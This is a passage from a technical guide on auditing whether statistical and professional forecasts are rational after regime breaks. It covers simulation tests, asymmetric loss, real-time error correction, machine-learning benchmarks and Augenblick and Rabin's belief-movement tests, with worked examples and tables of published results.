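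At the 5% level, the simulation test changes two of the eight results. Over-reaction to current inflation is no longer significant in the inflation forecasts after 1983. But the test on revisions now rejects rationality for the output growth forecasts of the same period, so the simulation test is not simply more lenient than the ordinary one.

In rolling 40-quarter windows, most of the survey's slopes fall inside the range that the large model produces 90% of the time. Hajdini and Kurmann conclude that the test doesn't decisively reject full-information rationality. But when they fed the model the actual history of the US economy, it produced waves that were generally smaller than the survey's and came at different times. Changes in monetary policy regime contributed little to the model's waves.

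The simulated forecaster in this test knows the true process and the current regime. A rejection therefore rules out the possibility that the errors came from a fully informed forecaster that was unlucky with its regimes, but they could still have come from a rational learner. To test whether a rational learner could have made them, an auditor should replace the fully informed forecaster in the fourth step with a benchmark learner that sees only the data available at each date. Farmer and colleagues did something similar in their simulations of slow learning.

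### What the assumed process can excuse

The result also depends on the process the auditor assumes. In the two-regime model, the strong rejection of rationality in the regression on forecast revisions relies on regimes that almost never change. Hajdini and Kurmann note that events since 2008 and the experience of other countries make those estimates of persistence doubtful. When they assumed less persistent regimes and more uncertainty about that persistence, they found it "relatively easy" to reach a point where neither regression rejected rationality. An auditor with enough freedom to choose the regimes and their probabilities could therefore make almost any forecaster's errors look consistent with rationality.

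The outcomes limit this freedom. In the invented inflation case, the adjusting model's last five errors averaged about 1 point. Suppose someone defends its forecasts as rational because they reflected the move to 5% inflation but allowed for a return to 2%. If the chance of a return in the next quarter is q, the rational forecast is 5 − 3q, and the error is 3q if inflation stays at 5%. An error of 1 point requires q to be one third. The chance of five quarters without a return would then be 13%, which is believable. With the same error, the chance of ten such quarters would be less than 2%. The frozen model's errors of 3 points would require q to be 1, which a single quarter without a return refutes.

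An auditor can limit the freedom further by fixing the regime probabilities, like a learner's prior, before looking at the forecast errors. It also helps to simulate a forecaster with a known defect, such as one that gives each observation half its proper weight. If the defective forecaster's slopes usually fall well inside the range for rational forecasters, passing the test is little evidence that the audited forecaster is sound.

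### Regressions that break

The regression on revisions can also find under-reaction where there is none. Suppose that in one regime errors average +1 and revisions +0.5, because inflation keeps rising faster than expected, while in an equally long second regime they average −1 and −0.5. Within each regime, revisions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with the errors. A single regression over both regimes gives a slope of 1.0. If the forecaster over-reacted in both regimes, with a slope of −0.5 in each, the combined slope would still be 0.75, and the auditor would wrongly diagnose under-reaction.

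Something like this appears to have happened with US inflation forecasts. In *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors* (2026), Joshua Stillwagon applied Bai and Perron's break tests to this regression for 1969–2016. According to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, the average forecast under-reacted only after 1999. In earlier regimes, the slopes were insignificant but the average errors shifted. The full-sample regression had masked over-reaction by individual forecasters, which was significant at the 1% level in every regime once Stillwagon allowed for breaks. Bordalo and colleagues also found that individuals over-reacted across many series, but Stillwagon's result undermines using one full-sample slope to describe how forecasters behave. The breaks coincided with changes in Federal Reserve leadership.

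Other estimates confirm that the slope is unstable but differ on when it was positive. Hajdini and Kurmann's slope for inflation forecasts is 1.01 over 1970–2019 but 0.11 from 1983. Tabor and Roman Frydman used another method of finding breaks, as Tabor reports in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* They found a significantly positive slope only from 1972 to early 1974, and nothing after 1980 that resembles the under-reaction Stillwagon finds since 1999. An auditor can conclude that a single slope for the whole period is misleading, but shouldn't rely on under-reaction in any particular decade.

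In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) ran the regression separately for 24 professional forecasters and found structural breaks in its coefficients. They argue that the coefficients would be constant if the economy switched between a fixed set of regimes with fixed probabilities. They conclude that models that assume this must be wrong, whether the forecasters in them are rational or biased.

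This argument is weak when the record is short. The coefficients are constant only in very long samples, and Hajdini and Kurmann's simulations of exactly this kind of process produced large, significant swings in short ones. The breaks are evidence against such a process only if the same break test rarely finds as many in data simulated from it. An auditor can check this by running the break test on each artificial sample in the simulation test and comparing the number of breaks with the number in the real record.

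Frydman, Stillwagon and Tabor think the breaks come from changes that nobody could have foreseen or even assigned probabilities to. Rational forecasters would then make systematic errors that shift in unpredictable ways. This may well describe the years after 2020 better than any list of known regimes. But it is hard to use in an audit, because without those probabilities an auditor can't simulate a rational forecaster, and the explanation could fit any errors.

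### When errors in one direction cost more

A rational forecaster can also fail the standard checks if it deliberately biases its forecasts because errors in one direction are worse for it. A finance ministry may find it more embarrassing to underestimate a deficit than to overestimate it, and a hospital may prefer too many beds to too few.

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show that even a slight difference in costs can upset these checks. A simple version of their cost function is

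cost = α × e² if the forecast was too low, and (1 − α) × e² if it was too high

where e is the error and α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the costs are symmetric. With α at one third, forecasting too high costs twice as much as forecasting too low by the same amount. If the outcome is normally distributed around what the forecaster expects, the best forecast is then 0.28 standard deviations below that expectation. Over 100 independent forecasts, a test of the mean error at the 5% level would reject this rational forecaster about four times in five.

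Instead of assuming α, the test estimates it from the errors. A rational forecaster chooses its forecasts so that, on average, the cost of a small move up balances the cost of a small move down. For each fact v that it knew when forecasting, this requires

average of v × (1[e < 0] − α) × |e| = 0

where 1[e < 0] equals 1 when the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. If v is just a constant, the condition gives

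α = total size of negative errors / total size of all errors

The average error alone can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because some value of α will fit any average error. The test therefore adds other information that the forecaster had. When Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann applied it to oil price forecasts, they used the previous error and the previous oil price. A single value of α then has to satisfy several conditions at once, and if no value comes close enough, the test rejects rationality for that whole family of loss functions.

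For survey forecasts of US nominal output growth, an earlier version of *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* found strong evidence against rationality under symmetric loss but "considerably weaker evidence" when asymmetric loss was allowed. FORRT's replication database entry, *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, lists a 2020 study of European Union forecasts that largely upheld the original conclusions. That study also found that the European Commission's implied preferences had become more symmetric over time. Preferences can change, but if α has to be given a new value in every period, it only describes the errors and doesn't explain them.

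Asymmetric loss explains a steady bias much better than it explains the errors after a break. In the invented inflation case, all eight errors are positive, so the estimate of α is zero. A forecaster with that α would assign no loss to forecasting too low and would have no reason not to go below 2% or 4%. Even the smaller average error of 1 point in the last five quarters, with uncertainty of one point around the forecaster's expectation, would be justified only if the forecaster considered forecasting too high about 13 times as bad as forecasting too low by the same amount.

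With fixed preferences, the bias should keep the same sign in every regime and grow when outcomes become more uncertain. The European Central Bank's inflation forecasts don't fit this well. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* reports a 2025 study by Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, which found the forecasts unbiased on average but too low by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points when inflation was above 1.8%, even excluding the quarters of the 2021–22 surge. To explain that by preferences alone, one would have to argue that the bank minded low forecasts less when inflation was high, which would be odd for a central bank.

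A rational learner can also fail this test, because after a break its previous error helps predict the next one whatever the value of α. The test allows for an unusual loss function but still assumes that the forecaster knows the process that generates the data. Patton and Timmermann describe a trade-off in which an auditor can test forecasts without knowing the forecaster's loss function, but only by assuming more about that process. The process is what the auditor is least sure of after a break.

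It is usually easier to check directly how errors in each direction are weighted. The code that fits a statistical model normally contains the loss function, and ordinary least squares penalizes errors in both directions equally. If the model's operators say they added a safety margin afterwards, they should be able to show when they added it and how large it was.

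## Testing whether the errors could have been corrected at the time

A regression on a forecaster's whole record uses outcomes that were unknown when the early forecasts were made, so it can show that the forecasts were biased, but not that anyone could have known this in time to improve them. To test that, an auditor can go through the record in date order, correct each forecast using only the errors visible by then, and check whether the corrections make the forecasts more accurate.

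Eva and Winkler (2023) argue in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* that only evidence that errors could have been corrected at the time should count against rational expectations. They borrow the idea from finance, where Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal found that variables that seemed to predict stock returns over a full sample were almost useless for predicting them in real time.

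### Correcting one forecast at a time

The test works as follows:

1. At each date, collect the errors on earlier forecasts whose outcomes have already been published.
2. Estimate the suspected bias from those errors. For a constant bias, this is their average. For other biases, it is a regression of the errors on something the forecaster knew, such as its latest revision.
3. Add the predicted error to the new forecast.
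4. Move to the next date, estimate the bias again, and repeat.

Eva and Winkler then compare the sums of squared errors (SSE) of the two sets of forecasts:

ΔSSE = (SSE of original forecasts − SSE of corrected forecasts) / SSE of original forecasts

A value of 0.1 means the correction would have cut squared errors by 10%. A negative value means it would have made the forecasts worse.

If a forecast looks three quarters ahead and outcomes are published a quarter late, the newest usable error comes from a forecast made a year earlier. A correction based on past errors therefore cannot respond to a break for about a year.

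Eva and Winkler use the first 40 periods only for estimation and require at least 80 periods of data. To find out how large ΔSSE can get by chance, they simulate 10,000 histories in which nothing predicts the errors. Simulated errors close together in time are still correlated, as they are when forecasts overlap.

In the invented inflation case, suppose the auditor corrects each forecast by the average error since the break. Over quarters two to eight, this reduces the adjusting model's sum of squared errors from 14.9 to 7.1, so ΔSSE is 0.52. For the frozen model, which keeps forecasting 2%, ΔSSE is 0.99. The correction helps the frozen model in every quarter, but it helps the adjusting model only until the sixth. In the last two quarters, it makes the adjusting model's forecasts more than a point too high.

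### Which biases survived

Eva and Winkler tested 23 series of professional forecasts: 12 macroeconomic series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and 11 interest rates and spreads from the Blue Chip survey. Most of the forecasts in the main results are for three quarters ahead. The table shows how much three corrections would have reduced squared errors in the average forecast.

| Forecast | Corrected by average past error | Corrected using latest revision | Corrected using last known error |
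|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | −41.6% | −2.3% | 12.2% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | −7.3% | 1.5% | −4.0% |
| Real GDP | −4.0% | −11.9% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment rate | −2.9% | −25.1% | −3.2% |
| Housing starts | −4.3% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| Federal funds rate | 6.1% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 29.5% | −0.1% | −4.6% |
| Baa corporate bond yield | 40.2% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

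Most corrections would have made the macroeconomic forecasts less accurate. The second column uses the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression without its constant. When the pandemic hit in 2020, forecasters cut their GDP forecasts, and correcting for under-reaction would have cut them further, but the economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied. For consumer prices, the correction would have slightly improved the forecasts overall, largely because of 2021 and 2022, but would have made them worse between 2007 and 2020.

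When many corrections are tested, some will succeed by luck. Eva and Winkler applied the three corrections in the table and one based on the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression to the 12 macroeconomic series. Five of these 48 tests found a significant improvement at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce two or three. They think such isolated successes are probably luck. That may be too dismissive, because four of the five were significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 0.5 on average, though two of those four concern housing starts. Leland Farmer's *Discussion of "A Comprehensive Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation"* (2023) recommends formal procedures for handling so many tests.

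The interest-rate results are much stronger. Adding the average past error to each new forecast would have improved the forecasts of all eight interest rates by 6% to 40%, but not the forecasts of the three spreads between them.

The other robust result is that individual forecasters whose earlier forecasts were above the panel average tend to forecast too high again. Eva and Winkler call this excess dispersion, and correcting for it would have reduced squared errors in all 23 series, by 1% to 21%. One possible cause is that forecasters want to stand out from their rivals. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a single model by comparing its predictions with the average prediction of several other models.

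Even this result depends on the details of the rule. When Eva and Winkler added a constant to the correction for deflator inflation, a 14% improvement became a 16% deterioration. The constant is meant to capture a bias shared by all forecasters, which is hard to estimate in real time. After a break, however, the auditor often wants to test that shared bias.

### Optimal learners that fail full-sample tests

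A bias that shows up only in a full-sample test may result from optimal learning. Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, prove this for a simple stock market. Each company's dividend growth depends on J characteristics of the company, such as its size, plus noise. Investors know the characteristics but have to learn how much each one matters. They care only about expected returns, so a stock's return is their forecast error.

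Martin and Nagel assume that these investors update by Bayes' rule, with a prior that matches the distribution from which the model draws the true coefficients. Part of any pattern in past data is noise, so the best the investors can do is shrink their estimates toward zero. They therefore underuse the real patterns and still believe some of the noise. Both mistakes are related to the characteristics, so a researcher who later regresses returns on those characteristics will detect the mistakes.

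The size of the problem depends on how many characteristics there are. If they are uncorrelated, the investors' mistakes multiply the average squared test statistic for each coefficient by

1 + 1 / (t + J/(Nθ))

Here N is the number of companies, t is the number of periods of learning (each roughly a decade), and θ is the ratio of predictable to unpredictable variance in dividend growth. With 1,000 companies, four periods and θ = 1, the factor is 1.25 for 10 characteristics and 1.22 for 500. A joint test, which adds up the squared statistics, would reject these ideal investors at the 5% level about 14% of the time with 10 characteristics and about 93% with 500. In Martin and Nagel's simulations, the rejection rate exceeded 90% when the number of characteristics was more than half the number of companies.

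Real-time tests avoid this problem. Suppose the researcher estimates the pattern in one period and uses it to choose stocks in the next. The average profit is zero, because the investors had already made the best use of everything the researcher knew. A reliable profit must therefore have another explanation, such as compensation for risk, a bias, or a prior that didn't match reality.

Martin and Nagel also compared the two kinds of test on US stocks, using 238 predictors built from each stock's own past returns. In full-sample regressions, returns were predictable throughout. Out of sample, predictability was much weaker and had practically disappeared in recent years. Likewise, if an auditor regresses a model's errors on all of its hundreds of inputs over a short record, even an ideal learner may appear to have misused many of them.

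The average profit is zero across all the sets of coefficients that the investors considered possible, but we observe a history generated by only one of them. In a single history the average profit is generally not zero, so an ordinary t-test can too often reject the hypothesis that investors learn optimally. Martin and Nagel suggest measuring the uncertainty with the average squared profit instead of the variance around the sample mean, because that variance leaves out the luck of the particular history. They call this a heuristic solution.

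### A machine-learning benchmark

Eva and Winkler's corrections are simple, so forecasts that survive them might still have been improvable by someone who used more information. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (2022), in *Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, tested this with a machine-learning model of the form

machine forecast = a + b × survey forecast + weighted sum of public data

If the survey forecast made the best use of all this information, a and the weights on public data would be 0, and b would be 1. The model selects from about 70 predictors, which condense hundreds of economic and financial series. Each quarter, it re-estimates the weights using only data published before the survey's deadline. How strongly it shrinks the weights and how much past data it uses depend on what worked best in the most recent quarters.

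From 1995 to 2018, the machine's squared errors were 15% lower than those of the median professional forecast for inflation and 12% lower for GDP growth. From 2013 to 2018, they were 37% and 18% lower. Over the whole period, the machine's squared errors for inflation were 38% lower than those of the median household forecast, but only 5% lower than those of the average professional forecast.

The machine gave the median professional inflation forecast an average weight of 0.40 and otherwise relied on public data. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that forecasters trust their own judgement too much. But when they used only the latest revision to correct the average inflation forecast, squared errors rose by 29% to 69%, depending on the estimation window. Forecasters can therefore have ignored useful information even when a simple correction doesn't improve their forecasts.

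Some large errors do not count as bias under this benchmark. The machine's forecasts missed the Great Recession, with errors about as large as those of professional forecasters. Bianchi and colleagues therefore measure bias as the survey forecast minus the machine's forecast at the time, rather than minus the eventual outcome. The website *Bias Tracker* publishes updated machine forecasts on the same principle, now made with a neural network.

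The GDP result depends heavily on one design choice. When long-term interest rates are low compared with short-term ones, the machine may switch to a simpler forecast for recessions. It did so only once, before the 2001 recession. Bianchi and colleagues report in an online appendix that without the switch, the gain over the median professional forecast falls from 12% to 4%. They defend the rule by noting that pre-1995 research had already linked such interest rates to recessions. They also chose not to add credit spreads, whose importance became clear only after the financial crisis. This defence is reasonable, but they designed the rule after 2001, and most of the gain comes from a single recession.

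### Defects the test can miss

Estimating a correction in real time adds noise to the forecasts. If the bias is constant and errors are independent, correcting by the average of n past errors pays on average only if

(bias / standard deviation of the noise)² > 1/n

With 40 past errors, the bias must exceed 0.16 standard deviations for a correction based on their mean to improve the forecasts on average. If the bias is 0.3 standard deviations and the auditor has 80 errors, a full-sample test of the mean error will detect it about three times in four. A real-time correction over the last 40 periods will make the forecasts at least slightly better about as often, but will improve them significantly less often than that.

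A bias that changes is even harder to correct for. In the Michigan survey of American households, average inflation expectations stayed above actual inflation for about two decades from 1990. After 2020, inflation rose faster than expectations, and a correction that lowered the forecasts made them worse. Over the whole record, the correction reduced squared errors by 24% when estimated with hindsight but by 3% when estimated in real time. In a household survey that began in 2013, it reduced them by 25% with hindsight but increased them by 10% in real time.

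Eva and Winkler think instability explains more of their weak results than low power does. They tried to allow for it by estimating each correction from only the latest ten years of data, but this generally didn't help because the estimates became noisier. A defective model may therefore pass the test if it is too slow after some breaks and too fast after others.

### Good learners that can fail

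A rational learner can also make errors that someone could have corrected at the time. Raising the two-process learner's forecasts by the average recent error would help after a real break, but it would add noise in histories without a break, which are far more common.

Martin and Nagel obtain a similar result when they give investors a prior under which the coefficients are smaller than they usually are. These investors make too little use of real patterns, so a researcher can predict their errors in real time. Martin and Nagel note that such investors need not be irrational, because nobody could have told them the true distribution. If investors instead expect coefficients that are too large, they react too strongly to noise, and a correction based on past errors tends to adjust their forecasts in the wrong direction.

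The errors in the interest-rate forecasts are the clearest failures in Eva and Winkler's results, but they may come from slow learning about how long changes in rates last. The rational learner that Farmer and colleagues simulated also forecast too high, so the same correction might well have improved its forecasts. An auditor can check this by applying the correction to a benchmark learner's forecasts, in both the real record and simulated ones. If the correction helps the audited model no more than it usually helps the benchmark learner, the failure is not evidence of a defect.

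An unlucky prior is a good explanation for a year or two of correctable errors. After decades of them, anyone defending the forecaster should also explain why it didn't learn from them, for example because similar runs of errors had reversed before. The yearly gains from correction should also shrink as a rational learner catches up. If the cumulative gain keeps growing at the same rate for many years, a fixed bias becomes more likely.

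### Keeping hindsight out of the correction

The correction in the invented inflation case used hindsight, because it averaged only the errors since the break, and nobody knew in the second quarter that a break had occurred. Suppose the model's operators had instead decided years earlier to correct every forecast by the average of the last four errors. This would have cut squared errors by about 63% over quarters two to eight, for a total reduction of about 9 after the break. But it would have added about 0.37 to the expected squared error in each of the 40 calm quarters before the break, or about 15 in total. An auditor who looks only at the quarters after the break would fault the operators for not using this correction, but over all 48 quarters it would have made the forecasts about 8% less accurate.

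The auditor should therefore write down the rule, including its variables and estimation window, before calculating any corrected errors. The auditor should also set the evaluation period in advance, along with how much the rule must reduce the errors for the model to fail the test. If the auditor tries several rules, the procedure for choosing between them should also use only past data, as the machine benchmark does. The evaluation period should include calm years, unless the rule has a trigger that would have worked in real time.

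Revised data can make a forecaster look worse than it was. When Bianchi and colleagues gave their machine the figures available in 2018 instead of those available at each date, its advantage over the median professional forecast rose from 12% to 21% for GDP growth and from 15% to 21% for inflation. Corrections should therefore use data as first published. Eva and Winkler also score the forecasts against first releases, while Bianchi and colleagues use figures published a year after the period being forecast. Either choice can be reasonable if the auditor makes it in advance.

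The auditor can also introduce hindsight when tuning the correction. Standard cross-validation divides the record into random blocks, so later data can help choose a rule for earlier dates. Martin and Nagel find that predicting backward in time is harmless in their model, but that model assumes dividend growth follows the same process in every period. With real inflation data, tuning the machine by standard cross-validation turned its 15% advantage into a 4% disadvantage.

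Even a careful test on old data involves some hindsight, because someone usually chose which bias to test for after seeing part of the record. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression became well known because it fitted data that Eva and Winkler partly reuse in their evaluation. This overlap makes the regression's poor performance for most macroeconomic series more striking and its successes less convincing. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing a correction now and applying it unchanged to the model's new forecasts to see whether it improves them, although this may take years with quarterly data.

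## Testing how beliefs are revised

If a forecaster states probabilities, an auditor can start testing them before the outcomes are known, because Bayes' rule limits how they can be revised. For example, the forecaster may revise the probability of a lasting rise in inflation dozens of times before anyone knows whether it happened.

A Bayesian can't expect its own probability to rise, or to fall. Take the forecaster who gave a 2% chance to a lasting move in inflation and raised it to 29% after a reading twenty times likelier under such a move. Suppose a reading that high has a 40% chance after a lasting move and a 2% chance otherwise. Beforehand, the forecaster expects one with a probability of 2.76%. Any other reading would lower its probability to 1.23%. Weighted by their chances, 29% and 1.23% average exactly 2%:

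average of next p, given everything known now = p now

If the average were 3%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 3%. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

An auditor can test for drift by multiplying each revision by any number the forecaster knew beforehand and checking whether the products average zero. Multiplying by 1 tests whether revisions tend upward or downward, and multiplying by the previous revision tests whether one revision predicts the next. Regressions of errors on revisions rely on the same principle but can be run only after the outcomes are known.

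The probability must refer to one fixed proposition, such as "inflation will average more than 4% in 2028". "The new regime is in effect now" is unsuitable because "now" refers to a different quarter each time. A forecaster that gives this statement a 95% probability, and thinks regimes switch in 5% of quarters, should give it 90.5% for next quarter before seeing any new data. A drift test would wrongly count that decline as an error.

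Rational revisions can also go in one direction for a long time. Traders who expect a 2% chance of devaluation each month initially put the chance of one within two years at 38%. Each quiet month lowers this estimate by one or two points, because less time remains. If no devaluation comes, the auditor finds 24 downward revisions in a row. The revisions average zero only when the average includes the rare jump to 100% that a devaluation would cause, weighted by its probability.

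### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the martingale property into a test of whether a forecaster changes its mind too much or too little. For a proposition that is either true or false, they define

movement = sum of (change in p)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

uncertainty reduction = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

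For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability now and q the probability after the next revision. Then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and p − q averages zero, so their product also averages zero. Adding up the steps extends the result to a record of any length. The right-hand side is positive when the probability moves back toward 50%, so excess movement means that the forecaster moves back toward 50% more often than its own probabilities imply.

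In the inflation example, the high reading produces a movement of 0.073 and raises uncertainty from 0.020 to 0.206. Any other reading produces almost no movement and lowers uncertainty by 0.007. When each reading is weighted by its probability, movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.0021.

Uncertainty is zero once the outcome is known, so expected movement over a complete record equals the initial uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a forecaster that starts at 50% and 0.0475 for one that starts at 5%. An auditor can test this by averaging the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over many revisions and dividing the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin, in a 2019 working-paper version, recommend using this test only if total movement is at least 3. Without such a rule, the test would reject forecasters like the currency traders, whose total movement in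 two quiet years is only 0.006, against an initial uncertainty of 0.237.

Testing the revisions of a point forecast requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. For a Bayesian, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in the forecast's variance. Suppose the adjusting inflation model's seven revisions all concern the same distant quarter. Their squares add up to 1.0, but whether that is too much depends on how uncertain the model was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if the forecaster states no variance and the range of possible outcomes is unknown, no sequence of point forecasts, however erratic, can be evidence that the forecaster isn't Bayesian.

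### Which faults change the balance

Most faults in updating fit a simple formula in log-odds:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β × log-likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of the probability of the new evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. For a Bayesian, α and β both equal 1. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50%, receive 20 signals that are each correct 75% of the time, and then learn the truth.

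| Fault | Weights | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reaction to evidence | β = 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Neglect of the prior | α = 0.75 | 2.44 |
| Under-reaction to evidence | β = 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Confirmation bias (too much weight on the prior) | α = 1.25 | 0.90 |

Neglecting the prior has the largest effect because the forecaster keeps discarding part of what it has learned. It never becomes certain, so the total movement in its beliefs keeps growing.

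When a forecaster gave evidence 85% of its proper weight, the movement test detected the error 63% of the time with 100 simulated series. A test for correlation between successive revisions detected it 14% of the time, and a simple drift test 8%. But when the forecaster updated perfectly from a prior of 60% instead of the correct 50%, the drift test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%.

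The movement test also misses the crudest defect, not updating at all. A forecaster that predicts 5% until the outcome arrives looks like a Bayesian who received no information. If the event happens 5% of the time, the forecaster's average movement is exactly 0.0475, the value the test expects. The auditor needs the error-based tests to detect this defect.

Random noise in the stated probabilities has the opposite effect. If each report contains independent noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the noise adds 0.0008 to the expected excess at every revision. Over 60 revisions it adds 0.048, as much as the total expected movement of a forecaster that starts at 5%. Reporting less often reduces the problem, and the test remains valid on any set of dates chosen in advance.

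### Forecasters, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three very different sources of probabilities.

| Source | Events | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events, 2011–14 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Algorithm of the baseball website FanGraphs, 2006–10 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, 2006–14 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

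The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than a Bayesian's should. Noise in their reports could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the probability is near 50%, which seems too large. The excess was also a stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated with excess movement in the second half at 0.71.

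FanGraphs' win probabilities moved slightly too little. Its algorithm finds similar situations in about ten years of past games and reports how often the team won. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the link between situations and results may have changed during that time, which would make this a small case of a model still fitting an old regime. They also suggest a fault that could occur without a break, in which the algorithm uses a fact at one moment, such as a 2–0 lead, and ignores it once the score is 2–1. They note that the algorithm is still well calibrated, so a calibration check would not have detected that its probabilities moved too little.

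Excluding very small trades lowers the Betfair ratio to 1.01. The ratio is close to perfect because prices moved too much early in games and too little late in them, and these two errors nearly cancelled out.

### One break cannot convict a forecaster

Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average across all the outcomes the forecaster considered possible. An auditor who examines the forecasts because a break happened is looking at an unusual subset of those outcomes.

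Suppose a perfect Bayesian gives a break a 5% chance, the break is real, and the evidence arrives as many weak signals. Its expected movement follows from three facts:

1. By Bayes' rule, a history that has reached probability p is p/0.05 times as common among real breaks as among all histories.
2. When p takes a small step, p³ rises on average by 3p times the squared step.
3. Over all histories, the average of p³ goes from 0.05³ to 0.05, because p ends at 1 in 5% of them and at 0 in the rest.

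Over all histories, the squared steps weighted by p therefore add up to (0.05 − 0.05³)/3 on average. Dividing by 0.05 gives the expected movement when the break is real:

(1 − 0.05²)/3 = 0.33

| | Share of histories | Expected movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break is real | 5% | 0.3325 | 0.0475 |
| There is no break | 95% | 0.0325 | 0.0475 |
| All histories | 100% | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

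When the break is real, the perfect Bayesian's beliefs move seven times as much as its uncertainty falls, compared with a ratio of 1.20 for the volunteers. If one conclusive signal had revealed the break instead, movement would have been 0.95², or about 0.90. If an auditor stops measuring when the learner reaches even odds, uncertainty has risen to 0.25, so uncertainty reduction is negative.

Augenblick and Rabin also give a limit for a single record, but it doesn't help here. For a Bayesian that starts at 5%, total movement reaches 0.95 at most 5% of the time. Real breaks make up 5% of the histories, so the limit allows movement to reach 0.95 in every one of them.

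The test therefore needs many episodes, or many separate series, chosen before anyone knows which ones contain a break. Fifty forecasts of the same inflation surge count as little more than one episode. With a starting probability of 5%, the auditor needs about 63 resolved series to meet the rule of thumb and roughly 600 to have an even chance of detecting a 20% excess. With a starting probability of 50%, about 65 series give the same chance of detection.

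The auditor can remove much of the distortion by measuring movement only from the date the forecaster's probability first reaches 50%, which anyone could have identified at the time. After that date, in the weak-signal case, expected movement is 0.25 whether or not the break is real. One episode is still weak evidence, because the standard deviation of movement is about 0.20. This version of the test also ignores the period before the probability reaches 50%, where a slow learner spends most of its time.

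Even with many series, a wrong prior can cause excess movement. If breaks occur in 10% of the series, a forecaster that starts each one at a 5% probability of a break and updates perfectly will have a ratio of about 1.32. The drift test is better at detecting a wrong prior. Over 100 such series, the average probability would end about five percentage points above where it started, with a standard error of three points.

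### Measuring revisions against the evidence

If the auditor can quantify the evidence, a much sharper test is available. The economist David Grether used it in 1980 to study how people weigh priors and evidence. The auditor calculates the log-likelihood ratio of each new observation and runs the regression

change in log-odds = constant + β × log-likelihood ratio + u

For a Bayesian forecaster, the constant is zero and the slope is one. A forecaster under-weights evidence if its slope is below one and over-weights evidence if its slope is above one.

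Comparing changes in log-odds with the log-likelihood ratio of each observation separates two forecasters whose errors were hard to distinguish after a shift from 0 to 1. One initially gave the shift a 5% probability and gave evidence half its proper weight, while the other started at 0.3% and weighted evidence correctly. If the first observation is 1.5, its log-likelihood ratio is 1. The first forecaster's log-odds rise by 0.5, from 5% to 8% in probability, and the second's rise by 1, from 0.3% to 0.8%. If the forecasters report their probabilities exactly, this one observation is enough to recover the slopes, or changes in log-odds per unit of log-likelihood ratio, of 0.5 and 1. Even if each reported log-odds contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, twenty observations would estimate each slope with a standard error of about 0.16, enough to distinguish the two.

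This test works with a single break because it compares each revision with the evidence that caused it. A run of data favouring the new regime raises both sides of the regression equally. The slope doesn't show whether 0.3% was a defensible prior, so the auditor has to judge that separately.

The test's accuracy depends on the auditor's likelihood ratio. A forecaster that believed the noise had a variance of 2 instead of 1 would calculate half the log-likelihood ratio and show a slope of 0.5, even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly. Data from before the break can often show whether that belief was reasonable. Forty observations estimate the variance with a standard error of about 22%, so a forecaster that had them would have little reason to believe the variance was 2. If the forecaster also had to learn the new level, the auditor needs a benchmark learner to calculate how likely each observation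 was at the time. Qiu used this kind of log-likelihood ratio for investors who ignore breaks.

Errors in measuring the evidence push the slope toward zero. In the example, the log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor uses revised data that differ from the original figures by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect Bayesian will have a slope of about 0.8. The auditor could easily mistake this lower slope for under-reaction.

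Probabilities of the current regime also need adjusting for the chance of a break between observations. If a forecaster gives the new regime a 1% probability and thinks a break has a 1% chance of arriving before the next observation, the new regime's probability should rise to about 2% even without new evidence. The auditor should make this adjustment before measuring the change in log-odds. Log-odds are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, and rounding distorts them when it is close to either.

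### Weak and strong evidence

A single slope can also hide overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they treat all evidence as closer to medium strength than it is.

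In the first experiment, 500 people saw a card drawn from one of two decks and had to say how likely it was to have come from each. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades. The mix varied, so that the log-likelihood ratio of a card ranged in size from 0.02 to 3. Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. On average, a card with strength S had a perceived strength of

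0.88 × S^0.76

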